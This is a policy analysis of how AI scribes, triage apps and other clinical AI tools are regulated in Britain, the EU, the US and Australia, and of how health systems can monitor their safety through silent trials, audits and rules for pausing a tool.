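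The VA classed its AI scribe as high-impact, so the scribe needed testing before launch, continued monitoring, human oversight and a way for people to appeal. Staff used the chatbots for much the same work without these safeguards, because VA leaders thought of the chatbots as something like search engines. One leader said the guidance was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". That level is the person typing the prompt, so the VA had in effect made that person the liability sink.

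After the inspectors' warning in January 2026, the VA brought its patient safety staff into AI governance and began developing an AI category for incident reports. It aims to finish carrying out the inspectors' recommendations by April 2027.

England's national system for reporting safety incidents already has categories for problems with AI. But the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), England's independent patient safety investigator, doubts that reporting works well enough. It opened an inquiry into AI scribes in hospitals on 6 August 2026, according to Bird & Bird's *AI Scribes in the NHS*. HSSIB's *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals* gives three reasons: hospitals are adopting scribes faster than anyone understands the risks, national work has concentrated more on efficiency than on safety, and the routes for reporting AI incidents are too immature to give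 confidence that staff are spotting new dangers.

HSSIB's inquiry will examine how scribes have harmed or might harm patients, and who is accountable for their safety. It expects to report in summer 2027, when the national rollout will be well under way, so the findings may come too late to influence many hospitals' first contracts.

HSSIB had already found similar weaknesses in an older technology. Its *Electronic prescribing and medicines administration*, published in May 2026, examined the software that most English hospitals use to prescribe drugs and record who has received them. In the invented case, the prescription for the wrong drug would probably pass through software of this kind.

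The investigators found no core national safety standards for designing or buying this software. Manufacturers assess their own compliance to get onto an NHS purchasing list, much as Ontario's scribe vendors did. The law requires manufacturers and hospitals to manage digital safety risks, but no national body checks that they do or enforces the requirement. Each trust must check for itself that the software is safe, and some lack the staff or expertise to do so. Hospitals often learn of faults through informal networks, so a hospital outside them may not hear about a problem that another has already found.

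HSSIB's *NHS hospitals shouldering digital prescribing safety risks* (2026) also describes confusion about the roles of the MHRA and the Care Quality Commission, which inspects hospitals. HSSIB recommended minimum national safety requirements, outside checks on compliance and more support for trusts. If oversight of prescribing software is this patchy, there is little reason to expect better oversight of AI scribes, which are newer and make less predictable errors.

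Doctors can report problems with medical devices to the MHRA through its Yellow Card scheme, though many don't know that it covers AI devices. But the scheme may not help with the scribe. HTN reports that, under recent MHRA guidance, products intended only to transcribe, summarise or draft letters for a clinician to review are not regulated as medical devices.

A hospital can do some of this work itself by recording which tools and versions were in use at any time, as NHS Resolution recommends. Those records would help a trust defend a claim and show whether the wrong drugs started appearing after an update.

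### What patients are told

Patients can catch some errors if they get the chance. The man in the example knew he had seen the doctor about itching, and he might have questioned a blood pressure drug if he had read the note.

Henrietta Hughes, England's Patient Safety Commissioner and deputy chair of the National Commission, said patients had told the Commission they want to know when AI is used and who is accountable if it goes wrong, Healthcare Management reports. The Commission recommended more openness about AI in patients' care and access to redress when care falls short. At present, what a hospital must tell patients depends on the tool and how staff use it. Under NHS Resolution's guidance, patients should be notified "where required", and consent should be recorded if it is the legal basis for using the AI.

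A patient who does know may still have little choice, as in the Canadian case of the doctor who insisted on using a scribe.

UK data protection law gives people some protection against important decisions that software makes alone, including a right to have a person reconsider them. This could help someone whom a triage tool sends straight to self-care. But if a clinician has approved the decision, the health service can argue that the software did not make it alone, and the patient would have to argue that the approval was not meaningful. The right doesn't help with an AI scribe, because it drafts notes and doesn't make decisions.

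An appeal is useful only if the patient knows that a tool was involved, can see what it produced and can reach someone who can change it. For AI scribes, a hospital could arrange this cheaply by sending each patient the signed note the same day, labelled as drafted by AI, with a simple way to report mistakes. Patients who are very ill or don't read English well would catch fewer errors, so the doctor would still have to check the note. The labels would also give the hospital the record of AI use that the VA lacked.

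## Which tools the law requires to be checked

Whether the law requires a tool to be checked before it reaches patients depends mainly on what its manufacturer says it is for. Device regulators in Britain, the European Union, the United States and Australia oversee software with a medical purpose, such as diagnosis or treatment, but mostly do not regulate administrative software. Software sold to save time often counts as administrative, even when it affects which patients are seen and how soon.

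### The medical purpose rule

In Great Britain, software is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for purposes such as diagnosing, preventing, monitoring or treating disease. The regulator judges that intention from the labelling, instructions and advertising. MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (July 2026) applies this rule to AI scribes with nine examples, including these seven.

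| What the product does | Medical device? |
|---|---|
| Transcribes a consultation | No |
| Summarises a consultation for the clinician to review | No |
| Turns a consultation into draft lists of problems and medicines for review | No |
| Drafts a discharge letter from the consultation and the patient's record | No |
| Summarises a consultation, and its maker claims that it guides diagnosis and improves outcomes | Yes |
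| Adds suggested diagnoses or treatments to the summary | Yes |
| Saves its own notes and orders tests without a clinician's review | Yes |

The two products that only summarise are identical except for the manufacturer's claims. A vendor can stay outside medical device law if it advertises minutes saved per shift, but has to comply if it advertises better outcomes for patients. Vendors therefore have a reason not to mention good evidence that their scribes help patients.

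Holding manufacturers to their claims makes some sense, because a regulator can read their advertisements but can't watch how every hospital uses their software. A company that promises better diagnosis should have to prove it. The MHRA also disregards a disclaimer such as "this product is not for diagnosis" if the vendor makes or implies medical claims elsewhere.

But the rule gives little weight to the harm an error could do. The scribe in the earlier example that wrote "hydralazine" for "hydroxyzine" would not be a medical device if it only summarised consultations, even if it put the wrong drug into a draft medication list.

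### What device status changes

Devices in Class I, the lowest-risk class, need no outside certificate. The manufacturer declares that the product complies and registers it with the MHRA. An outside body must certify devices in Class IIa and above.

Under the British rules, software that provides a diagnosis, or decisive information for making one, can be Class IIa, and most other software is Class I. If patients use the product themselves, even an indicative diagnosis may be enough for Class IIa. A triage app that tells a woman she may have appendicitis could therefore need an outside certificate. An app that tells her to rest at home without naming an illness might not need one, even though it could do her more harm.

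Class I is a weak check, but it legally requires the manufacturer to keep technical evidence, monitor the product's performance after sale and report serious incidents to the MHRA. The vendor of a scribe that isn't a device has none of these duties under device law.

This is a recent change for scribes in England. When NHS England set up its registry of scribe suppliers in 2025, it required them to hold Class I status. In *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision*, the Royal College of Physicians objects to the new position because scribes do more than transcribe. They also select which parts of a conversation are important enough to include, and the college calls them "inference machines". It also expects clinicians and trusts to bear more of the responsibility for errors. *Ambient voice technology regulation* (2026), from the technology industry's trade body techUK, welcomed the clarity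 of the new position.

The college's point about summaries is hard to answer. A summary is meant to leave things out, so a missing symptom is not plainly a fault, as it would be in a transcript. Ontario's test showed that summaries can leave out the wrong things. The MHRA treats transcription and summary tools alike because a clinician reviews the output of both, which relies on the clinician noticing what is missing.

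Still, the old requirement protected patients less than the college's alarm might suggest. The scribe in the Great Ormond Street study was a self-declared Class I device, according to MHRA's *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report*. Nobody outside the company had to certify its accuracy before hospitals used it. The protection patients have lost is the manufacturer's legal duty to watch for problems and report them.

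The MHRA ran that simulation to examine how new functions can change a product's scope and class. Vendors can add functions to a language model quickly, so a scribe that only summarises in March might suggest treatments after an update in April. The manufacturer would then have to treat it as a medical device, and a hospital that doesn't read the release notes could be using an uncertified device without knowing it.

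### Safety standards and self-certified suppliers

England also has two digital clinical safety standards that apply to health software in general, whether or not it counts as a medical device. DCB0129 covers manufacturers, and DCB0160 covers the organisations that use their products. According to NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, now in its third version, hospitals and practices that use a scribe must appoint a clinical safety officer, keep a hazard log of the ways the scribe could harm patients, and write a safety case, which is an argument that the remaining risks are acceptable.

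NHS England also wants hospitals to audit notes regularly, to collect their own monitoring data instead of relying on the manufacturer's, and to confirm that the scribe works for people with different accents. A hospital that did all this well would know more about its scribe than it could learn from a Class I registration. But the hospital writes its own safety case, and no national body checks it, as HSSIB found with prescribing software.

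The supplier registry has a similar weakness. Suppliers certify themselves and submit supporting evidence, including evidence of benefit in the NHS. NHS England makes only "preliminary completion checks" and does not endorse any of the suppliers. It is at least open about this, whereas Supply Ontario described its AI scribes as vetted.

On the day the MHRA changed its position, the two organisations wrote jointly to trusts and integrated care boards. In NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), they ask boards to assure themselves that:

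- users review and approve every output before anyone relies on it
- the organisation has considered automation bias
- contracts give it the right to audit the product and deal with problems, including when the vendor updates the model
- somebody reviews any new function that might turn the product into a medical device.

These requests are sensible, but each trust has to meet them separately. If 100 trusts buy the same scribe, 100 clinical safety officers will assess it.

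### The National Commission's recommendations

The National Commission asked for views on the existing rules before it made its recommendations. MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare Call for Evidence* (2026) summarises 761 responses received between December 2025 and February 2026. HTN reports that 73% disagreed that the current framework was sufficient to ensure safety and performance. Of the respondents, 61% thought the requirements for clinical evidence were insufficient, and 65% wanted more surveillance after launch.

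Respondents were unhappy for opposite reasons, so the 73% shouldn't be read as a demand for stricter rules. Among patients and the public, 77% called the framework too loose or somewhat loose, while 65% of industry respondents called it too restrictive or somewhat restrictive. Health professionals were divided, with 52% on the loose side and 37% on the restrictive side. Respondents chose to take part, so the percentages can't be generalized to the whole country, but the split between patients and industry is wide enough to take seriously.

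The Commission's September 2026 report tries to satisfy both groups. It made four main proposals, according to the MHRA.

**Staged authorisation** would allow a new AI model to be used under close supervision, then give it fuller authorisation once it had proved safe in practice. HTN adds that the first users could be health care providers that had proved they were ready for AI. This would get products to patients sooner while producing evidence that laboratory tests can't provide. It would work only if someone were willing to withhold fuller authorisation from a popular product.

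Continuous monitoring would replace reliance on a single approval. Manufacturers would report performance more regularly and have a clear way to tell the regulator when it got worse.

**Public safety information** would let anyone look up a particular AI device and see its reported incidents.

**Stronger powers** would include fines for manufacturers that break the law.

The Commission also criticised self-declared Class I status. HTN reports that many AI products have this status and that their risks and benefits are poorly understood as a result. Some may need more oversight than registration before anyone uses them. HSSIB's *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026) welcomed a further proposal that the MHRA advise manufacturers on human factors, meaning how people work with a product. A scribe that is safe only if a doctor reads every line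 would look worse under that approach than under one that assumes careful review.

The four main proposals concern medical devices, so they would add little oversight of an AI scribe that only summarises. A patient could look up incidents linked to an AI tool that reads mammograms, but presumably not those linked to the software that wrote her notes. The proposals that could apply to other tools are the broader, softer ones on shared responsibility, openness and redress. The Commission also wants health departments to develop a toolbox for providers to assess whether they are ready for AI, although HTN describes it as tailored to medical products.

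An updated definition of a medical device could bring more software under MHRA regulation. But the Commission's stated aim was to make the boundary clearer, which could still leave the same scribes outside it. NHS England and the MHRA presented their July decision on scribes as consistent with the Commission's approach, so they don't seem to expect a new definition to reverse that decision.

The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October (MHRA, *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations*, 2026). The MHRA has also opened applications for a new phase of AI Airlock, its programme for testing regulation on real products. This phase will focus on monitoring products after launch (Health Research Authority, *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published*, 2026). New fines and a new definition will presumably require changes to the law, so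 vendors don't face them yet.

### Three tools in four jurisdictions

The table applies the main rules to three of the tools described earlier: a triage app that patients use themselves, a scribe that only summarises, and a predictor of missed appointments. The answers are for typical products, and a manufacturer's claims or an extra function could change them.

| | Triage app | AI scribe | No-show predictor |
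|---|---|---|---|
| Great Britain: device law | Usually a device; outside certificate if it gives a diagnosis | Not a device | Not a device |
| England: digital safety standards | Apply | Apply | Apply if it can affect patients' care |
| EU: device law | Usually a device with an outside certificate | Probably not a device | Not a device |
| EU: AI Act | Usually high-risk | Probably not high-risk | Probably not high-risk |
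| US: device law | Device, but FDA may not enforce the rules | Generally not a device | Excluded by statute |
| US: transparency rules | Apply if supplied with a certified record system | Unclear | Apply if supplied with a certified record system |
| Australia: device law | Usually a device | Not a device | Not a device |

Device law treats the no-show predictor as administrative everywhere, whether the clinic uses it to help patients attend or to double-book them.

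#### The European Union

Device law is one of two routes by which a tool can be high-risk under the EU's AI Act. According to MDCG (2025), guidance from the EU's expert group on medical devices, an AI medical device is high-risk if an outside body has to assess it. Simple self-certified Class I devices therefore fall outside the category (RAPS, *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*).

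European device rules put most software that informs diagnosis or treatment in Class IIa or above, so fewer products can be sold without an outside body's certificate than in Great Britain. Northern Ireland follows the European rules, so a manufacturer might certify its own triage app for Liverpool but need an outside body's certificate to sell it in Belfast.

The Act also classes some uses of AI as high-risk because of the decisions involved, even if the tool has no medical purpose. These uses include triaging emergency patients and helping public authorities decide who is eligible for essential services such as health care, or whether to reduce those services. If a European authority used machine learning to set home-care hours, as Arkansas did with its algorithm, it could not avoid the rules by calling the software administrative.

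A no-show predictor probably falls outside the list because it affects when a patient is seen, not whether she is eligible. A GP triage app may not count as emergency triage either, though medical device law would usually cover it. Listed tools that do only narrow or preparatory tasks are exempt unless they profile individuals.

Makers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks throughout the product's life, use suitable data, design for human oversight and state how accurate the system is. The EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A hospital that starts a two-year contract for an AI triage device in December 2026 will be 20 months into it before the duties apply. According to RAPS, the European Commission may also exempt devices from some of the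 duties to avoid regulating them twice. Ordinary device law continues to apply in the meantime.

#### The United States

The administrative exemption in American law comes from the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, which says that software for the administrative support of a health care facility is not a medical device. The Act's examples include scheduling appointments, deciding eligibility for health benefits, and using past claims to predict future use of services. The risk score that predicted patients' spending instead of their illness seems to fit the last example. The FDA can bring some kinds of exempt software back under device law if it finds they are likely to cause serious harm, but it can't do this for administrative software.

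The Act also exempts some software that advises clinicians. Among other conditions, the software must not analyse medical images, and clinicians must be able to review the basis of each recommendation independently. The FDA had expected exempt software to offer a range of options, but in January 2026 it said it did not intend to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, provided that the software meets the other conditions.

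The exemption depends on whether a clinician is able to check the recommendation, even if she doesn't do so. A single answer gives a hurried doctor less to compare it with, but a list of bad options would be no safer.

That exemption covers only advice to professionals, so an app that advises patients is in principle still a device. However, the FDA often chooses not to enforce the rules on low-risk products. It then doesn't expect manufacturers to register these products or submit them for review (Bipartisan Policy Center, 2025). The FDA has taken this approach to simple symptom checkers that suggest possible conditions and when to see a doctor. A product can therefore meet the legal definition of a device without the FDA having reviewed it.

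Tools outside the FDA's reach fall under a patchwork of federal rules, state laws and voluntary standards, according to Pennic's *Oversight Beyond the FDA* (2025). Stanford HAI's *Pathways to Governing AI Technologies in Healthcare* describes one federal rule, from the health department's office for health information technology, that requires transparency about algorithms in both administrative and clinical software. Companies that sell certified record systems must tell hospitals about the predictive tools they supply, such as what data the developer used and how it tested for accuracy and fairness.

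A hospital can therefore get information about a no-show predictor that the FDA has no power to review. But the rule sets no minimum accuracy, and it doesn't cover tools from other companies that a hospital buys separately. In late 2025 the office proposed removing much of the rule to reduce the burden on developers.

#### Australia

The Therapeutic Goods Administration, Australia's device regulator, makes much the same distinction as the MHRA. A scribe is a device, and needs approval before sale, if it interprets the conversation to suggest a diagnosis or treatment that the clinician didn't mention, but not if it only records and summarises what people said.

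The debate there has been mostly about products that cross the line after launch. In a 2025 review, the regulator reported that some scribes had begun to suggest diagnoses or treatments and that vendors might be supplying them illegally. Clinicians may not realise that a new feature has changed the software's legal status. The line falls in the same place in the British examples, so British hospitals can expect the same problem.

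### Light rules or rules based on the decision

Opponents of new rules have a good case about cost. Paragon Health Institute (2024), an American think tank, argues that duplicated regulation raises developers' costs, and that more rules can't make up for agencies' lack of staff and expertise. techUK complains of duplicated checks within the NHS and warns against classing low-risk AI as a medical device. Small companies may give up because they can't spread the cost of compliance over as many customers as large ones can.

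Delay can also harm patients. If a reminder tool would prevent 100 missed appointments a month, a six-month review would mean 600 more missed appointments. The review would probably find nothing worth fixing.

The calculation gives a different result for triage. If an app handles a million requests a year and 2% are urgent, there are 20,000 urgent patients. If a review led the vendor to raise sensitivity from 85% to 90%, the app would identify another 1,000 of them a year. That might well justify a six-month delay, unless the patients would have had no triage at all in the meantime.

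Both tools can save staff time, and a vendor could describe either as helping patients get appointments, but they differ in what happens to a patient when the tool is wrong. That difference is the main argument for classing tools by the decision they affect, as the EU does with its list of high-risk uses. Classing them this way would also remove vendors' incentive to advertise only the time saved.

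Almost everything in a hospital eventually affects care, and a regulator that reviewed all of it would have little time for the dangerous products. One option is to require checks only for tools whose wrong outputs could delay or deny care, or change treatment, before anyone is likely to notice. This would cover an app that sends patients to self-care but not a text reminder. AI scribes are harder to classify because their risk depends on how well doctors read the drafts, and the share of errors they caught varied too much across the experiments to give a clear answer.

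Classifying tools by the decision they inform would mean regulating hospitals as well as vendors. The company that makes a no-show predictor may not know whether a clinic uses it to offer patients taxis or to double-book appointments, so the clinic would have to declare the use and accept the resulting duties. Vendors would probably find that fairer than answering for every use of their software. Hospitals would have more paperwork, but a single national review of each product could replace some of the assessments that trusts now repeat. That would also address part of techUK's complaint.

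## How a health system can monitor patient outcomes as well as savings

A national review can keep a bad product away from patients, but it can't show how a good one will perform in a particular hospital. A researcher quoted in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* warns that an AI tool that works in one hospital may not work in another. *Reflections on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), from ai@cam at the University of Cambridge, argues that hospitals have to ask whether a system is "being used safely, here, by these people, for this purpose". To answer that, they need a routine that begins before launch and continues for as long as the tool is in use. Health systems have tried each part of this routine, though mostly on different tools.

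### The outcome and the minimum

A health system should first write down how the AI could harm patients. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) judges human oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, so a health system that hasn't named the harm can't tell whether its oversight works. For GP triage, the harm might be an emergency admission or death within seven days of advice to stay at home. The evaluators of DrDoctor named clinical outcomes as well as cost in advance, so they could report that they found no sign of harm.

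The next step is to set a minimum accuracy that no saving can offset, which Ontario's scribe list lacked. The Swedish breast screening trial had such a minimum, a limit on interval cancers. AI-supported reading met it, but if it had not, the 44% cut in readings would not have made up for the failure.

A triage service might require a sensitivity of at least 90%. The lean setting in the earlier example has a sensitivity of 85%, so it would be unacceptable however much time it saved. The service should apply the minimum to the lower end of the confidence interval. Otherwise, a product could pass after being tested on only ten emergencies, if it caught all ten.

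Scoring schemes also need a separate minimum for accuracy to be safe. Health Innovation Network's *NHS TEST*, an assessment applied to AI scribes, scores benefits in 12 domains, from clinical effectiveness to environmental sustainability, and uses the scores to sort products into tiers. A high sustainability score shouldn't make up for recording the wrong drugs in a patient's notes.

### Silent trials

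In a silent trial, the tool runs on live data while clinicians treat patients as before, without seeing its output. *STEP* (2026), which describes software for running such trials in pathology, explains that they can expose failures that tests on old records don't, including missing data and predictions that arrive too late to use. The computer fault that kept 29% of women's images from the AI in Grampian is the kind of failure to look for.

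From January to June 2024, Great Ormond Street Hospital ran a silent trial of a model that used a child's first day of data to predict whether a cardiology stay would be short (one to three days) or long (four or more). Rigny, Biggart and colleagues (2026) report in *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* that the model was 88% accurate on past records and 77.6% accurate across 1,052 live admissions. The share of wrong predictions nearly doubled, from 12% to 22%, though the paper calls the two results consistent. The share of long stays that the model predicted would be short also rose, from 9% to 18%. A manager who had planned beds using the figures from past records would have expected some beds to be free when they were still occupied.

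The silent phase is also the easiest time to look for missed patients. In the triage example, 10,000 people contact a service and 200 need urgent care. If clinicians already assess every request, they will also assess the 30 urgent patients whom the lean setting would have missed, and the service only has to compare their decisions with the tool's. After launch, nobody routinely examines those patients. However, the service saves no time during the trial, and the comparison will miss some of the tool's mistakes because clinicians make mistakes too.

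An NHS trial tested software that moves suspicious chest X-rays up the queue. According to *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, the findings helped staff choose the software's settings and prepare the safety case that English standards require.

A silent trial can't show whether clinicians will rely too heavily on the tool or whether patients will follow its advice. *Real-world Deployment and Evaluation of PErioperative AI CHatbot (PEACH)* (2024) describes how Singapore General Hospital went slightly further by testing a chatbot for staff who prepare patients for surgery. Five nurses and five junior doctors made their decisions first, then asked the chatbot and recorded whether it agreed. This order protected patients from bad advice, but it also prevented the hospital from measuring how often staff would have followed that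 advice.

*STEP* cites a review that found 75 of these trials in 16 countries, but *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* reports that no formal guidelines exist for running them. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* offers a reasonable list of what to measure, including sensitivity, specificity, calibration, the number of alerts and results for different groups of patients.

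It can also be unclear whether a trial counts as research, which affects the approvals it needs. Singapore General's research office classed its test as quality assessment and required no ethics review, while the NHS managers approved theirs as a service evaluation. The Health Research Authority (2026) has called for greater clarity about what counts as research.

### Rollout in random order

A randomised trial is the best test of whether patients do better once clinicians act on a tool's output, but *AI as an intervention* points out that these trials are expensive. A cheaper option for any health system that introduces a tool in stages is to draw lots for the order. The University of Wisconsin did this in its scribe trial, where clinicians who were still waiting for the tool served as the comparison group.

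Suppose that 40 of every 10,000 people who contact a group of GP practices have an emergency admission within a week. Half the practices start using a triage tool in autumn, and the rest wait. By January the figure is 56 in the practices with the tool and 50 in the waiting group. A before-and-after comparison would attribute 16 extra admissions per 10,000 people to the tool, but 10 of those are due to winter, since the figure rose by 10 in the waiting group too. The remaining 6 could reflect some difference between keen and reluctant practices if the practices had volunteered to go first, but that is much less likely if they were chosen by drawing lots.

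Penda Health, a private clinic group in Kenya, combined this approach with silent running. It randomly chose some clinicians to receive AI Consult, a language model that shows red, yellow or green alerts during a visit. The software ran unseen for the other clinicians, so Penda could compare what each group did in visits that triggered an alert. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) reports that Penda also found, only after going live, that slow computer systems were delaying the alerts.

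NHS England is already introducing its triage tool in stages, so it could choose at random the order in which the remaining areas join without delaying the final date of April 2028.

### Balancing measures

A balancing measure is a measure of harm or quality that managers track alongside an efficiency target to see whether efficiency gains are making care worse. Each kind of AI tool needs a different balancing measure, and the organisation that makes the saving often doesn't hold the data needed to track it.

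| Tool | Saving | Balancing measure | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GP triage | Fewer requests to review | Emergency admissions and deaths within seven days of self-care advice | Hospitals and death registers |
| AI scribe | Minutes per note | Serious errors per 100 signed notes, checked against recordings | The hospital, if it keeps recordings |
| Overbooking | Slots filled | Average wait for each group of patients | The clinic |
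| Discharge prediction | Bed days released | Readmissions and deaths within 30 days | Several hospitals and death registers |
| Mammogram reading | Fewer readings | Interval cancers | Cancer registers, up to two years later |

A valuation can easily omit a balancing measure. In its business case, NHS England describes the benefit of shorter stays as less time in hospital "whilst maintaining safe care", but its typical valuation counts only bed days, not whether care stayed safe.

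The ambulance call centre in the Great Ormond Street scribe study tracked quality as well as speed, and its quality scores showed no evidence that the scribe had made staff's work worse.

A hospital should choose two or three patient outcome measures in advance. If it watches ten unrelated ones, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. Staff would soon learn to ignore the alarms.

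### The cost of finding missed patients

Balancing measures will miss some harm, so the service also has to review patients the tool did not flag. In the triage example, the lean setting flags 1,980 fewer requests than the cautious one, which saves 165 hours of clinicians' time at 5 minutes per request. The lean setting leaves 7,870 requests unflagged. Auditing a random 5% of them at 10 minutes each takes about 66 hours, or 40% of the time saved. The sample would probably contain only one or two of the 30 missed patients, and about one audit in five would contain none.

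There are cheaper ways to find missed patients, though each has a blind spot.

| Check | Clinicians' time | Missed patients expected |
|---|---|---|
| Random 5% of unflagged requests | 66 hours | 1.5 |
| Same number, mostly from just below the threshold | 66 hours | About 3 |
| Unflagged patients who go to A&E within a week | 17 hours | 12 |

The check in the second row samples 300 requests from those that only the cautious setting would have flagged, and 94 from the rest. It finds twice as many missed patients but gives a poor estimate of how many had very low scores. The figures in the third row assume that 100 unflagged patients go to A&E, including the 12 missed patients from the earlier example, and that the service can link its records to the hospital's. This is by far the most efficient check, but it can't find the eight who neither called back nor went to A&E. Only a random audit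 might find them. Doing both the random audit and the A&E check would take about 83 hours, half the saving.

A cautious threshold is a better way to find missed patients than a random audit. It finds 20 more urgent patients for 165 extra hours, or about 8 hours each, while the audit takes 44 hours per missed patient. The audit is still worth doing because it measures the tool's performance, but a service should subtract the audit hours from the saving before deciding which threshold to use.

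In the Finnish study of a symptom checker, nurses rated every patient, which avoided the sampling problem and let the researchers discover the tool's low sensitivity.

### Rules for pausing a tool

Before launching an AI tool, a hospital should decide what would make it stop using the tool, because stopping gets harder once managers rely on the savings. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a research review, reports limited direct evidence on how organisations monitor, adapt and retire models in routine practice. Hospital staff did switch off a sepsis alert during the COVID-19 pandemic, but they were responding to an emergency.

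A rule based on audits alone would be slow to detect that a tool has got worse. Suppose the triage service pauses its tool if a single audit of 5% of requests finds five or more missed patients. If the tool is still missing 30 patients in 10,000, the chance of pausing it by mistake is about 2%. But if it starts missing 60, the chance that the audit triggers a pause is only 18%. Pausing when four audits find a total of 11 or more missed patients raises that chance to about 65%, with a 4% chance of a mistaken pause. By then, however, the service has handled 40,000 requests.

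So the service also needs triggers that don't depend on rare events.

- If some requests stop reaching the tool, or the share it flags changes sharply, staff go back to reviewing everything until they know why.
- If a patient dies soon after the tool sent them to self-care, a clinician reviews the case within days.
- If the vendor changes the model, the new version runs silently first. The MHRA has promised draft guidance by December 2026 on managing changes to AI devices, according to Healthcare Today's *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full* (2026).

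For each trigger, the health system should name a person who can pause the tool without asking whoever is responsible for the savings target. Gaube and colleagues warn that poorly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, because it makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it.

The service also needs enough staff to carry on without the tool. Even moving from the lean setting back to the cautious one takes another 165 staff hours for every 10,000 requests. A practice that had used the saving to leave a post empty might not have those hours, and would then have to keep using an unsafe tool or let patients wait longer than is safe.

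### Evidence before rollout or during it

NHS England's July announcement started an argument about how much of this should happen before a national launch. *NHS App gets AI triage in GBP 10bn tech overhaul* (Stan, 2026) reports that health leaders questioned the evidence for the triage tool. *AI might help the NHS—but we need to build the evidence*, a BMJ article, compares AI with new medicines. A medicine needs regulatory approval and an assessment by the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which judges whether treatments are worth their cost to the NHS. Doctors also expect randomised trials before widespread use, and the system keeps private and public interests apart. The article argues that spending on the scale of £10 billion should be based on evidence in the same way.

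The evidence for scribes and AI triage is weaker, but NHS England holds that patients expect rapid adoption and that it can study the benefits during delivery. Some outside evaluation is under way. In February, *Ambient voice technology in health care* (Shand and Morris, 2026) announced the first findings of a rapid study of scribes, with a further phase to come.

The comparison with medicines has limits. A vendor may replace its model several times during a five-year trial, whereas a drug stays the same. Waiting for a trial that reports in 2030 would also delay any help for patients who can't get through to their GP today. Some questions, such as whether clinicians stop checking the model's output after six months, can only be answered in everyday use.

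Studying a tool during its rollout works only while some patients don't have it and the NHS can still withdraw it. Once every App user has AI triage, England will have nobody to compare them with. Another problem is that NHS England has promised to understand the *benefits*, and a study designed to measure saved time could miss the harm completely. The Health Foundation's survey suggests that most people would accept a delay in return for stronger evidence.

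The disagreement is smaller than it looks if the rollout will take almost two years anyway, because a silent trial would delay the first areas by some months and randomising the order of the rest would delay the programme very little. The case for gathering evidence first is strongest when software sends patients away without a clinician seeing them. It is weaker for AI scribes, because a hospital that keeps recordings can check a sample of notes starting on the first day and correct any errors.

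### Who can do the checking

Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs, systemic oversight of performance across many cases, and compliance oversight, which enforces rules and contracts. A doctor reading a draft note can provide only real-time oversight, but several bodies could provide the other two kinds.

| | Capacity | Independence | Access to data |
|---|---|---|---|
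| Hospital committee | Varies widely; often weak in small hospitals | Low, because the hospital gets the savings | Good for its own patients, poor once they go elsewhere |
| NICE or another national evaluator | Specialist staff, but for few products at a time | High | Mostly studies and what vendors submit |
| Auditor general | A few large inquiries | Very high | Broad legal powers over public bodies |
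| Vendor | High technical skill | Very low | Errors across all its customers, but few patient outcomes |

Ontario's auditor had the independence and access to obtain and publish the evaluators' findings on the approved scribes. But her report came about a year after doctors could start buying from the list, and Supply Ontario was free to reject one of her main recommendations. An auditor can show that a programme lacks good checks, but can't monitor a tool every week.

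NICE usually does its work before a technology is widely used. According to Policy Connect, a think tank, the government's ten-year plan would expand NICE's role to include assessing digital tools and decommissioning outdated ones. That could give England the national evaluator the BMJ article calls for. But a tool can be unsafe without being outdated, and NICE would need data from hospitals to know that a recently approved tool had got worse.

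Vendors can spot a fault that affects every hospital, such as an AI scribe that confuses two drugs, long before any single customer does, but they also have the most to lose by reporting it. A contract can partly address this conflict of interest by requiring the vendor to send its error reports to a national body as well as to the hospital.

A small hospital needs to audit about as many requests as a large one for the audit to be useful. A service with 1,000 triage requests a month saves 16.5 hours by using the lean setting. If it audited 394 unflagged requests, as the larger service did, it would spend 66 hours, four times what it saved. Ten such services could instead pool their results, with each auditing 5% of its unflagged requests in under 7 hours.

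The NHS is building a shared cloud platform for screening that will let hospital trusts across the country join AI trials, according to the government announcement *AI to be trialled at unprecedented scale across NHS screening*. A comparable service for triage and scribes could run silent trials, link records and analyse pooled audits. A small hospital would still have to check that its data reach the tool, watch the share of patients flagged and review its own sample of cases, since a pooled average can hide a fault at one site.
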